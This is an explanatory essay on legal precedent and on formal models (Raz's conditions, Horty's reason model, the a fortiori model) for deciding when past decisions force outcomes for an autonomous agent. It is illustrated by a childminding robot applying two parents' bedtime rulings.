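# Following precedent as a guide for autonomous agents: can it be defined precisely enough to compute?

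## Following precedent, and what it would mean to define it for a machine

A precedent is a decided case that bears on how someone may decide a later one. Courts in England, the United States and other common-law countries develop much of their law through precedent. A judge settles a dispute and gives reasons, and later judges treat that decision as a constraint on their own, so no legislature has to write a complete set of rules first.

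Some computer scientists and philosophers want autonomous agents, meaning software or robots that act without a person directing each step, to work from past decisions in the same way. This requires a definition of "follow precedent" that is precise enough for a computer to check, and lawyers have not agreed on one. The philosopher John Horty writes in the introduction to *The Logic of Precedent* (2025) that law students learn the technique early and practitioners use it every day, but an adequate theory of it has been much harder to find.

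### The vocabulary of precedent

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, Grant Lamond distinguishes two ways an earlier decision can matter to a later one. It may be good evidence of the right answer, because able people reached it with time and information. Or it may have authority simply because the court made it, as common-law precedent does, so that a later court must respect it even while thinking it mistaken. Lamond adds that individuals rarely treat their own past choices this way, since we feel free to change our minds. Horty, by contrast, thinks that people reason from precedent all the time outside the law. The two views differ less than they seem to, because Lamond allows that many institutions besides courts bind themselves to their past decisions, and Horty's main everyday example, a household in which two people have agreed to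 respect each other's decisions, is already a small institution.

A judgment normally contains the facts, the disputed question, the court's reasoning, a ruling on the question and the result for the parties. The case rule, which lawyers call the *ratio decidendi*, is the part that binds later courts. It is the court's reason for the outcome, put in the form "reason, therefore outcome". Judges seldom write it out in a set form, and readers can disagree about how general it is. Lamond gives the example of a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it. The court held the manufacturer liable although she had no contract with it. That ruling could be read as covering drinks, anything people consume, or any article that can injure someone if its maker is careless. The rest of the judgment usually supports one reading over the others, but not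 always.

A court must either follow a binding precedent or distinguish it, which means declining to apply it because the new case differs in a way that matters. Suppose a court has ruled that a person who receives trust property transferred in breach of the trust must return it if she paid nothing for it. In a later case, the recipient also paid nothing, but she has since used the property as security for a loan. The ruling covers her if read literally, but the later court may let her keep the property because she relied on the gift and would now be worse off if she had to return it. The earlier decision remains good law for recipients who have not relied on the gift in this way.

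Overruling is more drastic, because the court rejects the precedent as wrongly decided and the precedent no longer binds anyone. Only some courts can overrule a given decision. A lower court cannot overrule a higher court's decision, though it can distinguish that decision.

Following precedent depends on when two cases count as the same. No two situations are identical, if only because they happen at different times, so "the same" has to mean the same in the respects that matter. Lawyers and philosophers dispute what those respects are. A machine needs a general test for sameness, although a person can often judge a particular case without being able to state one.

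### Two decisions about staying up

In a slightly simplified version of Horty's household example, Jack and Jo have two children, Emma and Max. Emma has just turned nine, and Max is twelve. The parents treat each other's decisions about the children as precedents.

One night Emma asks Jo whether she can stay up and watch television. She has done her chores but has not finished her dinner. Jo says yes, because Emma is now nine. The next night Max asks Jack the same thing. Max is also at least nine, has done his chores and has not finished his dinner, but unlike Emma, he has unfinished homework. Jack says no, because of the homework.

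| | Counts for staying up | Counts against | Decision | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emma | nine or over; chores done | dinner unfinished | allowed (Jo) | nine or over |
| Max | nine or over; chores done | dinner unfinished; homework unfinished | refused (Jack) | homework unfinished |

The second and third columns list factors, which are features of a situation that always count for one outcome and against the other. The two decisions form a very small case base, which is the stored set of precedents.

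Max can complain that Jo's case rule lets children of nine or over stay up, and he is twelve. Jack can answer by distinguishing the cases, because Max's involves unfinished homework and Emma's did not. This does not overrule Jo, since Emma's permission stands and her age is still a good enough reason for it on a night like hers.

Now the parents go out and leave a childminding robot in charge, with the two decisions in its memory and an instruction to follow them. On Saturday Emma asks again. Her chores and homework are done, and this time she has eaten her dinner. The case is easy to decide because she has everything that won her permission before and less against her.

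On Sunday Max has done his chores and eaten his dinner but still has homework to do. Jack's stated reason suggests a refusal. But on the night Jack refused him, Max hadn't finished his dinner either, so someone who looked only at the facts and the outcome could fairly object that Jack has never ruled on homework alone.

On Monday, a seven-year-old cousin is staying with the family. She has done her chores but not finished her dinner. Neither parent has decided anything about a child under nine. On Tuesday, Max wants to see a lunar eclipse at half past nine, and everything else is the same as on the night Jack said no.

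### Why not write rules instead

Jack and Jo might prefer to leave the robot a list of rules. With four yes-or-no features there are only sixteen kinds of evening, and they could quickly decide what the robot should do in each. With twenty features there would be more than a million. A worse problem is that they would not have thought to include the eclipse.

Aristotle described this difficulty in Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He argued that laws must be general, but that on some matters no general statement is correct in every case. Legislators therefore provide for the usual case, knowing there will be exceptions. Aristotle attributed this problem to the variety of human affairs rather than to the law or the legislator, which suggests that more careful drafting would not solve it. His remedy was equity, which corrects the law where its generality makes it fail. The judge should decide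 as the legislator would have if he had been present and known the facts. Aristotle compared this to the lead measuring strip that builders used on Lesbos, which bent to the shape of the stone.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in the chapter "Formalism and Rule-Scepticism" of *The Concept of Law* (1961), traced the trouble to two handicaps that every rule-maker has. The first is relative ignorance of fact, since nobody can foresee every combination of circumstances the future will bring. The second is relative indeterminacy of aim, which he explained with a rule against taking vehicles into a park. The rule-makers had cars, buses and motorcycles in mind, and had decided that quiet was worth excluding them. But they had never considered how much quiet to give up so that a child could play with an electric toy car, so they had no aim on that point for the rule to express.

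Hart's second handicap is a problem for Aristotle's remedy. Asking what the legislator would have said assumes that an answer already exists. If the aim was never settled, somebody has to settle it now, and Hart says that this is a choice. A robot that asks itself what Jack would have said about the eclipse has the same problem. It may be able to make a good guess at what Jack will say when he gets home, but he has not yet made a decision for it to find.

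Hart still thought rules work well where few circumstances would change our view of an act, as with killing, or where having a fixed practice matters most, as with which side of the road people drive on. Examples also have this problem. He imagines one father who tells his son that every man and boy must take off his hat on entering a church, and another who takes off his own hat and says that this is the right way to behave. The second boy has to guess more, including whether it matters which hand he uses or that the hat goes under the seat. A precedent with a case rule attached lies between the two, since it gives an example together with a reason.

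Companies that build AI models face a similar choice. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, says that clear rules are transparent and predictable and make violations easier to spot, but that they often fail to anticipate situations and do harm when followed rigidly. Judgment adapts better but is less predictable and harder to evaluate. Anthropic generally prefers judgment, with a small number of fixed rules. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) looks to law for help with situations that specifications leave open, and reasoning from past cases is one of the methods it suggests adapting. Precedent is attractive because each decision can respond to the circumstances of its case, as judgment does, and if past decisions constrain later ones exactly, other people can check whether an agent has respected that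 constraint.

The AXAIS project takes up the idea directly. Agata Ciabattoni, a logician at TU Wien, leads it with Horty and Cristinel Mateis, an AI researcher at the Austrian Institute of Technology. The Vienna Science and Technology Fund (WWTF) is supporting it with €594,956 from December 2024 to November 2028. According to the fund's description, *Acquiring and explaining norms for AI systems*, writing norms by hand in a formal language can be impractical, and machine learning leaves people unsure what the system has learned, which makes its decisions hard to justify. The researchers therefore plan to combine language models with logic and legal reasoning, partly to translate existing codes of norms into symbols with a clear meaning, and partly to build up complex norms from simple decisions, as courts do.

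The robot childminder comes from related work by Ilaria Canavotto, Horty and Eric Pacuit. Canavotto presented the work at a 2023 seminar. The seminar report, *Normative Reasoning for AI*, edited by Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, explains that norms under such a scheme would grow piecemeal, through many separate decision-makers, and in response to particular circumstances.

### What a semantics of precedent is

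In logic, a semantics is an exact account of what statements mean and therefore what follows from them. A semantics of precedent does something similar for decisions. It is a mathematical function that takes a case base, a description of a new situation, and a proposed outcome, and returns one of three answers. The outcome is forced if the opposite decision would contradict the case base, and excluded if the outcome itself would contradict it. Otherwise the situation is free, and the decision-maker may go either way. Where only two outcomes are possible, as with staying up, forcing one is the same as excluding the other.

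Under any sensible definition, Emma's permission should be forced on Saturday. The decision on Monday, with the young cousin, looks free. The result for Sunday depends on the definition, particularly on how much weight it gives to the reason Jack stated. One candidate, Horty's reason model, treats each decision as a ranking of the reasons on either side.

Tuesday shows how much the function's answer depends on the description. If the description omits the eclipse, the evening looks exactly like the one on which Jack refused Max, so the function returns refusal as forced. The answer is definite, but it doesn't take into account the only thing that was new about the evening.

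A semantics of precedent is meant to supply a rule for judging decisions, but it is easily confused with a prediction of them. Suppose Jack comes home tired on Thursdays and says no to everything. A good forecaster will expect him to refuse Emma on a Thursday even if the facts match the night Jo allowed her to stay up. The forecast is correct, but the refusal still contradicts the case base. Hart drew the same distinction using a game with an official scorer. A drunk scorer may record a run when the batsman never moved, and his ruling will stand. But a player who keeps his own count is applying the scoring rule, as the scorer is supposed to do, rather than guessing what the scorer will record.

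Learning a general rule from the cases is yet another task. Many rules fit what happened to Emma and Max, including "children with unfinished homework must go to bed", "only girls may stay up", and "only children under ten may stay up". A learning program has to choose one of them on some basis, and that rule will then determine what happens on evenings about which neither parent has decided anything, whereas a semantics leaves those evenings open.

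The difference limits the comparison in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2025) between a court's precedents and a language model's training data, which both supply patterns that carry over to new situations. A court that ignores a binding precedent without distinguishing it has made an error that a lawyer can point to, whereas a model output that departs from a pattern in the training data was less probable but not necessarily wrong.

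### Four tests

The first requirement for a proposed semantics is that a computer should be able to work out, for any case base and any described situation, whether an outcome is forced, free or excluded. "Free" is a valid answer, but a definition could meet this requirement by returning it almost every time, so it also matters how often the past decisions force or exclude an outcome.

It should also stay stable as cases accumulate. Next month's decisions should be able to settle evenings that precedent leaves open today, but they should not reverse answers that earlier decisions forced unless someone overrules those decisions. Otherwise, neither the children nor the robot could rely on a precedent for long.

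People should also be able to see how it works. The robot ought to be able to tell Max which earlier decision rules out what he wants to do and which feature of his evening makes that decision apply. Correct answers don't guarantee this, since a program might always reach the answers his parents would approve of in a way that no one in the house could follow.

The last test is whether they can contest the result, which requires stated grounds and someone with the power to change the decision. Max may say that the robot has its facts wrong and his homework is done. He may accept the facts but argue that an eclipse makes this a different case. Or he may think that Jack's case was decided wrongly. He would have to take that complaint to his parents, because a robot told only to follow their decisions has no authority to overrule them.

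## How a rule can bind someone who is allowed to narrow it

When Jack refused to let Max stay up, he kept Jo's case rule but added an exception. If he may do that whenever he dislikes the result a rule gives, it is hard to see what Jo's decision required of him.

Legal philosophers have argued about this difficulty since the 1950s. It comes down to a short argument:

1. Precedents bind later decision-makers through the rules they lay down.
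2. Later decision-makers may change those rules by distinguishing.
3. A rule does not bind someone who may change it at will.
4. So precedents do not bind later decision-makers.

"Distinguishing", in the strong sense used here, means narrowing a rule that would otherwise cover the new facts. Broughton, in *Vertical precedents in formal models of precedential constraint*, notes that American courts more often use the word for showing that a precedent's rule does not cover the new facts, and nobody denies that every court may do that. If Jo had said that nine-year-olds may stay up, Jack could have pointed out that Max is twelve. But her reason was "nine or over", which covers Max, so Jack could avoid the rule only by changing it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whom Broughton quotes, thought it obvious that a rule cannot bind courts that have discretion to change it.

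### A rule that only overruling can change

The American law professors Alexander and Sherwin (2010), in *Los jueces como creadores de reglas*, deny that a court may change the rule of an earlier court of equal rank by distinguishing. They want such courts, like Jack and Jo, to treat the rules in past opinions as "serious rules". A court facing a serious rule works out what the earlier court meant, deduces the result for the present facts and decides accordingly, even if its own best judgment favours the other side. Under this strict rule model, Jack could only let Max stay up or overrule Jo. He could not make an exception and still claim to respect her rule.

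Alexander and Sherwin take the position of someone designing a legal system for people who share broad values but disagree about what those values require in particular situations. Even with good intentions, such people often go wrong because the right action for one person depends on what others will do. Suppose the neighbours want to send their daughter over to watch television on nights when Emma is up. They can plan if Emma's bedtime follows from a known rule, but they have to guess if the childminder decides each night what is best.

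Defenders of the strict rule model also distrust case-by-case judgment. A judge sees the two parties in court but not the other people who planned around an earlier decision, so judges tend to misjudge the value of that reliance. Alexander and Sherwin (2004), in *Judges as Rulemakers*, concede that judges who reasoned flawlessly would need no binding rules. Because real judges make mistakes, the model gives the earlier court authority to settle later disputes as well as its own.

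The case for binding rules depends on people's need to predict decisions and on the hope that fallible judges will make fewer errors overall. It doesn't depend on fairness between litigants. Alexander and Sherwin argue that if a court wrongly decided against one person, that is no reason to make the same mistake against the next.

Suppose Jack did overrule Jo, and the house rules are now that children with unfinished homework go to bed and other children of nine or over may stay up. On Tuesday, Max asks to watch the eclipse. His homework is unfinished, so the robot must refuse him, even if refusing defeats the purpose of the homework rule. Alexander and Sherwin call this seeming resistance to change the main drawback of their model. A court can overrule a bad rule, but the robot cannot, so Max has to wait for a parent.

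Serious rules will not cover every case, either. Where no rule applies, as with the young cousin on Monday, the court decides on whatever considerations seem best to it. If two serious rules conflict and interpretation does not reconcile them, the court must revise or reject one of them rather than weigh them against each other.

### Two limits on rewriting a rule

Many legal theorists have preferred to let the rules change. Edward Levi, an American legal scholar, denied in 1949 that courts settle a rule once and then apply it unchanged. In his account, they remake it from one case to the next. A. W. B. Simpson, an English legal historian, saw that this made the idea of a binding rule look paradoxical. The philosopher Joseph Raz, drawing on Simpson, replied that a power to change a rule need not be a power to change it at will. Broughton states Raz's two conditions on a rewrite:

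- It may only narrow the rule, keeping every condition in the original and adding at least one more.
- It must still support the outcome of every earlier case in which a court applied the original rule.

The standard model is the theory that courts may rewrite rules within these limits. Jack could have refused Max under any of the following rewrites of Jo's rule, but only one meets both conditions.

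| Rewritten rule | Narrower than Jo's? | Still supports Emma's permission? |
|---|---|---|
| Children of nine or over may stay up, unless their homework is unfinished | Yes | Yes |
| Girls may stay up | No, because it also covers the seven-year-old cousin | Yes |
| Children of nine or over may stay up if they have finished their dinner | Yes | No, because Emma had not finished hers |

The dinner rule is consistent with Jo's decision about Emma because it doesn't cover children who leave their dinner. But Raz also requires the rewritten rule to cover Emma's night and give the same answer Jo gave.

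These limits tighten as cases accumulate. Suppose Jo had already let Max stay up with his homework unfinished, again giving his age as the reason. With the homework exception, her rule would no longer support that decision, so Jack would have needed a different exception.

Broughton gives a real example with the same structure as Jack's rewrite. In *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966), the United States Supreme Court held that prosecutors may not use a suspect's answers to questioning in custody if the police have not read him his rights. In *New York v. Quarles* (1984), police chased an armed man through a supermarket, handcuffed him and asked where his gun was before reading him his rights. The Court accepted that the *Miranda* rule covered his answer, but added an exception for questions needed to protect people from immediate danger. *Miranda* had concerned questioning at a police station with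 no such danger, so the narrower rule still supported the earlier result.

### Making the limits exact

Raz's conditions are too loose for a machine when stated only in words. The rule "children of nine or over may stay up, unless they have eaten their dinner" meets them, because it is narrower than Jo's rule and still supports Emma's permission to stay up, since she had left some of her dinner. By narrowing Jo's rule this way, the robot could send Emma to bed on Saturday for having eaten her dinner.

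Horty's formal version, which Broughton sets out, restricts what can serve as an exception. Each precedent consists of a set of factors, a rule and an outcome. For a decision in favour of side *s*, the rule has this form:

R ∧ ¬R₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬Rₙ → *s*

R is a reason for *s*, and the exceptions, R₁ to Rₙ, are reasons for the other side. Under the rule, the decision should go to *s* if R is present and none of the exceptions is. Eating one's dinner is not a reason for going to bed, so it cannot be an exception to Jo's rule.

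To test a proposed decision, a program adds it to the case base and updates every rule. For each precedent, it finds the cases that went the other way even though the precedent's reason was present. It then adds the reason for each of those decisions to the precedent's rule as an exception. Finally, it checks that every updated rule still applies to the facts of its own case. If one does not, the standard model rules out the proposed decision. The program only has to compare each case with the others, so it always finishes.

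Jack's refusal of Max passes this test. Jo's rule becomes "nine or over, and not homework unfinished, therefore allowed", which still covers Emma.

On Sunday, Max has eaten his dinner but still has homework. Suppose the robot considers letting him stay up because he is nine or over. Jack's rule would then become "homework unfinished, and not nine or over, therefore refused". But Max was already nine or over on the night Jack refused him, so the updated rule no longer covers Jack's own case. Citing Max's finished chores fails in the same way, because he had done them that night too. The case base therefore forces a refusal.

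Tuesday's case is different if its description includes the eclipse and counts it as a reason for staying up. There was no eclipse when Jack refused Max, so Jack's rule can be narrowed to exclude eclipses and still support his decision. The robot may therefore decide either way.

Someone who programmed Raz's conditions directly from the English could get a different answer for Sunday. They could narrow Jack's rule to nights when homework and dinner are both unfinished, which would preserve his refusal but leave the Sunday decision open. Horty's procedure never does this, because it adds exceptions without changing the stated reason. His argument that the standard model and the reason model permit the same decisions is about this stricter, formal version of the conditions.

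Courts also differ over who may narrow a rule. According to Broughton, the United States Supreme Court may distinguish its own precedents, as it did in *Quarles*, but it requires lower courts to apply its rules as they stand, no matter how misguided they think those rules are. Broughton relies on what judges officially say they must do, so examples of judges quietly doing otherwise would not refute the claim. In England, by contrast, Lamond writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the Court of Appeal may distinguish a decision of the House of Lords, formerly the highest court, even when that decision's rule covers the case before it.

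The robot ranks below both parents, so its designers have to choose between these practices. It must refuse to let Max watch the eclipse if it follows the American practice, but may make an exception for him if it follows the English one.

### Treating past decisions as evidence

One can also accept the whole argument and conclude that precedents do not bind. Alexander and Sherwin (2012), in *Ordinary Reason Applied to Law*, call this the natural model. Under this model, a court decides what is best, all things considered, and treats past decisions as facts about the world rather than as sources of law. Those facts can still matter, because people may have planned around an earlier decision, and the judge who made it may have noticed something the present judge has missed. But past decisions never lead a court to a decision it thinks is wrong on balance.

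A robot built this way would decide each evening afresh. On Saturday it would consider Emma's age, how tired she looks, what she has to do the next day and Jo's earlier permission. The permission would matter partly as a sign that Emma can cope with a late night and partly because she now expects to stay up. If the reasons for bed were still stronger, the robot would send her to bed, and she could not complain that it had broken a precedent. In a semantics of precedent, the case base would leave every situation free.

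Emma's expectation gives her limited protection because, as Alexander and Sherwin point out, it is reasonable to expect consistency only from a decision-maker who is usually consistent. If the robot regularly departs from past decisions when it thinks it knows better, Emma should not have relied on them, and the robot has less reason to take her reliance into account. To know what will happen on Saturday, she would have to predict how the robot would judge the whole evening, perhaps including things she doesn't know about.

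Better judgment would remove only part of the problem. Alexander and Sherwin say that the natural model would be ideal for perfect reasoners with perfect information. But even if the robot reasoned perfectly from perfect information, the neighbours would not, and they would still have to predict what it would conclude about Emma's bedtime.

### Why these conditions and no others

Alexander and Sherwin regard the natural model and the strict rule model as the only plausible accounts of common-law reasoning. Alexander (2011), in *Precedential Constraint, its Scope and Strength*, goes further and concludes that only one of three models of precedent is both constraining and coherent. Raz's conditions rule out some decisions, which answers the charge that the standard model does not constrain. It is harder to explain why a court should have the power to narrow a rule under exactly these conditions.

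Rules normally exist so that people can treat a class of cases alike despite their differences. Lamond observes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that distinguishing works against this purpose, because a later court can avoid a rule by finding a suitable difference. But the court may not make every change that would improve the rule. Suppose Jack comes to think that chores matter more than age, and wants to replace Jo's rule with "children who have done their chores may stay up". The new rule would still justify letting Emma stay up, and it might be a better rule. Raz's conditions forbid the replacement anyway, because it would cover some children under nine.

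Some theorists have proposed further restrictions that would make the power less peculiar. Raz suggested that a later court may make only the change that the earlier court would have made if it had faced the new facts, which is close to Aristotle's remedy for general laws. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer proposed a presumption against distinguishing. Lamond replies that courts often distinguish without asking what the earlier court would have thought of it, and do not usually begin with a presumption against doing so.

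Arthur Goodhart, another legal scholar, argued that the binding rule had always been narrower and contained only the facts necessary to the result. Someone then has to decide which facts were necessary. In the case of the trust property, the necessary fact might have been that the recipient paid nothing, that she paid too little, or that she paid less than the best price on the open market. All three were true, and without the court's reasons there is no principled way to choose between them. Even if one were chosen, a later court could still distinguish the case, because a later recipient who also paid nothing might have relied on the gift.

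Lamond adds that common lawyers usually think the law already contained the distinctions they draw, even though the earlier court had not mentioned them, so they do not see distinguishing as changing the law. This view fits their practice better than the idea that they constantly amend rules, but it does not explain Raz's conditions. If Jack may change Jo's rule because he thinks he can improve it, why may he only narrow it? And why must he preserve what she decided about Emma, but not what she said about every other child of nine or over?

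## Precedent as an order of priority among reasons

When Jo let Emma stay up, she knew that Emma was nine, had done her chores and had not finished her dinner. She decided that Emma's age mattered more than the unfinished dinner. She did not compare age with unfinished homework, because Emma had none. Jack made that comparison the next night and decided that the homework mattered more.

Perhaps later decision-makers have to respect the comparison Jo made, rather than the general rule she used to express it. In that case Jack needs no power to amend her rule, because he has not contradicted her decision. He would have contradicted it if he had refused Max because of the unfinished dinner, since Jo had already decided that a child's age outweighed an unfinished dinner.

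### A decision on the balance of reasons

Lamond proposed this view in *Do precedents create rules?* (2005), where he argues that precedents do not create rules. A court that sets a precedent decides how the reasons balance in the case before it, and later courts must treat that decision as correct.

The woman who received trust property without paying for it had acted in good faith, and the trustee had the legal power to transfer the property. The court decided that these points did not outweigh the fact that she had received a gift in breach of trust. A later recipient who has borrowed against the property gives the court a new fact to weigh. A recipient whose only defence is good faith loses, because the first recipient had also acted in good faith. As Lamond explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a court that distinguished the earlier case on a fact already present in it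 would imply that the earlier court had got the balance wrong. It may do that only if it is able and willing to overrule the earlier decision.

The proposal also fits the way judges write. They describe the circumstances at length, although few of these appear in the case rule, and they spend little effort on the rule's exact wording. Both habits make more sense if judges are explaining how they weighed the facts than if they are drafting a rule.

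Other theorists think the principles that justify a decision bind later courts. This view also explains distinguishing, since a principle may not extend to the new facts. Lamond objects that courts distinguish on any good ground, including new considerations that outweigh the original justification even when that justification still applies. Courts also have to follow or distinguish a precedent only when its case rule covers the new facts, which is hard to explain if the principles are what bind them.

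Lamond's own view runs into difficulty when the later court thinks the precedent was a mistake. Suppose the court believes that the first recipient should have kept the property, and the new case concerns land, unlike the old one. The court might use that difference to avoid the precedent. Lamond replies that the court must ask whether the difference makes the recipient's argument stronger. If land raises no special considerations, the court has to follow the precedent. Alexander doubts that people can generally make such comparisons. A formal model avoids them by requiring someone to label each factor in advance with the side it favours, so a court cannot distinguish the new case by a difference that has no label.

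### Horty's definitions

Horty turned Lamond's proposal into mathematics, starting in 2011. Horty (2025) presents the result as a way for a group to construct a priority ordering among reasons. Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, sets out the reason model in a few definitions, which are easier to follow with short names for the household's four factors:

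- p1: nine or over
- p2: chores done
- d1: dinner unfinished
- d2: homework unfinished

The p-factors favour staying up and the d-factors favour going to bed.

A fact situation, X, is the set of factors present on one occasion. A reason, W, is a set of factors that all favour the same outcome, and it holds in X if all its factors are in X. A case is a triple (X, W, outcome), in which W favours the outcome and holds in X. The household's case base contains two:

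- Emma: ({p1, p2, d1}, {p1}, allowed)
- Max: ({p1, p2, d1, d2}, {d2}, refused)

Each case gives rise to a ranking. Let V be any reason for the side that won, and U any reason for the side that lost. Then

U < V if and only if U ⊆ X and W ⊆ V

where ⊆ means "lies within". In words, the case ranks W, and every larger reason for the same side, above every opposing reason that held in X. The larger reasons come in because, if Emma's age was enough to outweigh her dinner, her age and her chores together must be enough too. Every opposing reason that held in X comes in because W outweighed all of them together.

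Jo's decision therefore ranks {p1} and {p1, p2} above {d1}. It does not rank {p2} above {d1}, since Jo never said that chores alone would have been enough. Jack's decision ranks {d2} and {d1, d2} above {p1}, {p2} and {p1, p2}.

A case base is inconsistent if its cases rank some reason both above and below the same opposing reason. The reason model's one constraint is that a decision-maker may decide a new situation for an outcome, on a given reason, only if adding the new case leaves the case base consistent. An outcome is forced if no reason in the situation would permit the opposite outcome.

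Precedent constrains the reason for a decision as well as its outcome. Jack was free to refuse Max, but his reason had to include the homework. Refusing on {d1} alone would have ranked {d1} above every opposing reason that held that night, including {p1}, and Jo had already ranked {p1} above {d1}.

Mullins gives an example in which an airline refuses to carry a passenger's pet crocodile, although it is restrained by a leash or cage. A court holds that this is not discrimination, because the crocodile is a safety or hygiene risk. Another passenger then wants to bring an assistance dog, which is also restrained and poses some risk. The court may find for this passenger on the ground that the dog is an assistance animal, but not on the ground that it is restrained, since the crocodile was restrained too.

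### When two decisions contradict each other

Applying the definition of consistency directly would mean comparing every reason on one side with every reason on the other, and each new factor doubles the number of reasons on its side. There is a shortcut, because two decisions with opposite outcomes contradict each other exactly when each one's reason was present in the other's facts.

A case base containing (X, W, allowed) and (X′, W′, refused) is inconsistent if W′ was present in X and W was present in X′. The first condition means that the permission ranks W above W′, and the second means that the refusal ranks W′ above W.

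Suppose we know only that the two decisions rank some pair of reasons in opposite orders, V for staying up and U for going to bed. The permission ranks V above U, so V contains W, and U lies within X. The refusal ranks U above V, so U contains W′, and V lies within X′. It follows that W lies within X′ and W′ lies within X, so the reason for each decision was also present in the other case.

The two decisions are consistent because Jack's reason for refusing Max, d2, was absent on the night Jo allowed Emma, even though Jo's reason, p1, was present on both nights. They would have been inconsistent if Jack had given d1 as his reason.

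Two English cases about catching wild animals show how much can depend on the reason. In *Keeble v Hickeringill* (1707), the defendant fired guns to scare ducks away from land where Keeble trapped them for a living, and Keeble won. In *Young v Hitchens* (1844), Young had nearly closed his net around a shoal of pilchards when a rival rowed up and took the fish. Young lost because the fish were not yet in his possession.

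The ducks were not in Keeble's possession either. If the court found for him because he was on his own land, the decision is consistent with the one in Young's case, since Young was fishing in open water. If it found for him because he was earning his living, the two decisions conflict, because Young was earning his living too.

### A test for forced outcomes

The same shortcut shows when precedent forces an outcome. Suppose the robot faces a new situation, Y, and has to determine whether precedent requires it to let the child stay up. It can start with the safest way to refuse, which is to cite D, the set of all factors in Y that favour going to bed.

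Refusing on D contradicts a precedent (X, W, allowed) exactly when W is present in Y and D lies within X. A refusal that cited only part of D would contradict the same precedent, since that part would lie within X as well. If no precedent meets these two conditions, the robot may refuse on D. The same argument works with the outcomes exchanged, so in any consistent case base:

*An outcome is forced if and only if some precedent with that outcome has its reason present in the new situation, and the new situation has no opposing factor that the precedent lacked.*

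A program can apply this test with two comparisons for each precedent, so twice as many precedents take about twice as long.

Researchers in AI and law also express the test as a list of relevant differences between a precedent and a new case. For each precedent with the outcome in question, the list contains any factor in the precedent's reason that the new case lacks, and any opposing factor in the new case that the precedent lacks. If the list is empty for some precedent, that precedent forces the outcome. Other differences cannot change this. Some strengthen the support for the outcome, as when Emma finishes her dinner. Others weaken it only by removing a favourable factor that the precedent's reason did not include, as when she has not done her chores.

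When two decided cases have opposite outcomes, a relevant difference between them is a factor that is part of the reason for one decision and was absent from the other case. The decisions are consistent as long as there is at least one such difference. Emma's and Max's cases have exactly one, the homework.

The robot can now work through its week:

- **Saturday.** Emma's situation is {p1, p2}. Jo's reason is present and nothing counts against Emma, so permission is forced.
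- **Sunday.** Max's situation is {p1, p2, d2}. Jack's reason is present, and Max has nothing in his favour that he lacked when Jack refused him. Refusal is forced, even though Max has eaten his dinner, because the dinner was not part of Jack's reason.
- **Monday.** The young cousin's situation is {p2, d1}. She lacks p1, so Jo's decision does not force permission. She also lacks d2, so Jack's decision does not force refusal. The robot is free to decide either way.
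- **Tuesday.** Max's situation is {p1, p2, d1, d2} together with the eclipse, described as a factor for staying up. Jack's case had no such factor, so the robot is free, but to let Max stay up it must include the eclipse in its reason.

### Sixteen evenings, with and without the stated reasons

The objection that Jack has never ruled on homework alone succeeds under the a fortiori model, which uses only the facts and outcome of each case, not the stated reasons.

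Under this model, a precedent forces its outcome only in situations at least as strong for the winning side. Such a situation must contain every factor that favoured the outcome in the precedent, and no opposing factor that the precedent lacked. The reason model is less demanding because it requires only the favouring factors that appear in the stated reason.

The difference is clear across the sixteen evenings that the four factors allow. The table gives the forced outcome, if any, and each model under which it is forced.

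| | No d-factor | d1 only | d2 only | d1 and d2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No p-factor** | free | free | refused (reason model) | refused (both) |
| **p2 only** | free | free | refused (reason model) | refused (both) |
| **p1 only** | allowed (reason model) | allowed (reason model) | refused (reason model) | refused (both) |
| **p1 and p2** | allowed (both) | allowed (both) | refused (reason model) | refused (both) |

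Under the reason model, Emma's case forces four outcomes and Max's forces eight, leaving four evenings free. Under the a fortiori model, Emma's case forces two and Max's forces four, leaving ten free.

In the situation {p1, d1}, Emma is nine, has not finished her dinner and has not done her chores. Under the reason model, the robot must let her stay up, because Jo decided that being nine was enough to outweigh an unfinished dinner, and nothing else counts against Emma. Under the a fortiori model, the robot may decide either way, because Emma had done her chores on the night Jo gave permission, and the facts and outcome alone don't show whether Jo would have let her stay up otherwise.

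Of the four evenings that both models leave free, only the cousin's has factors on both sides to weigh. The other three are free only because the table allows a decision-maker to cite an empty set of factors. On {p2}, the child has done her chores and nothing counts against her, but a decision-maker could still refuse her by citing the empty set. If the robot had to cite at least one factor for every decision, it could only say yes on {p2} and only say no on {d1}, and it could not decide either way on the evening with no factors.

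Two decisions settle most of the household's evenings partly because there are so few factors. In general, one decision forces the outcome in 1/2ᵏ of all possible situations, where k is the number of factors in its reason plus the number of opposing factors that were absent. For Emma's case, k is 2, because the reason has one factor and d2 was absent. With ten factors on each side, a decision that cites one factor against three opposing ones settles 1 situation in 256. If four factors favoured the winner, the a fortiori model reduces this to 1 in 2,048. Some situations are more common than others, so a decision about a common kind of evening may be more useful than these fractions suggest.

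The formula also shows that decision-makers can control how many outcomes their decisions force by choosing which reasons to cite. If Jo had cited age and chores together, her decision would have forced two outcomes under the reason model instead of four.

*Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) shows that the a fortiori model is the special case of the reason model in which every reason contains all the factors that favoured the outcome. One can also recover the reason model from the a fortiori model by removing from each precedent the winning factors that its reason left out. Emma's case then counts as a decision to allow {p1, d1}, and permission follows in any situation that favours it at least as strongly.

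Liu and colleagues also prove that a case base is consistent exactly when some function fits all its cases after this trimming. The function must label every possible situation as a win for one side, a win for the other or undetermined, and a side that wins in one situation must also win in any situation that is stronger for it. A consistent case base could therefore be part of a complete set of answers that follows this rule, even if nobody has worked out the rest.

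The a fortiori model works even when nobody recorded a reason or readers disagree about what the reason was. Mullins connects it with Goodhart's view that a precedent binds through its material facts. On that view, a court's stated reasons help later courts to identify those facts but do not bind them separately. The disadvantage is that the model forces fewer outcomes, and that Jack's explanation to Max makes no difference to what happens on Sunday.

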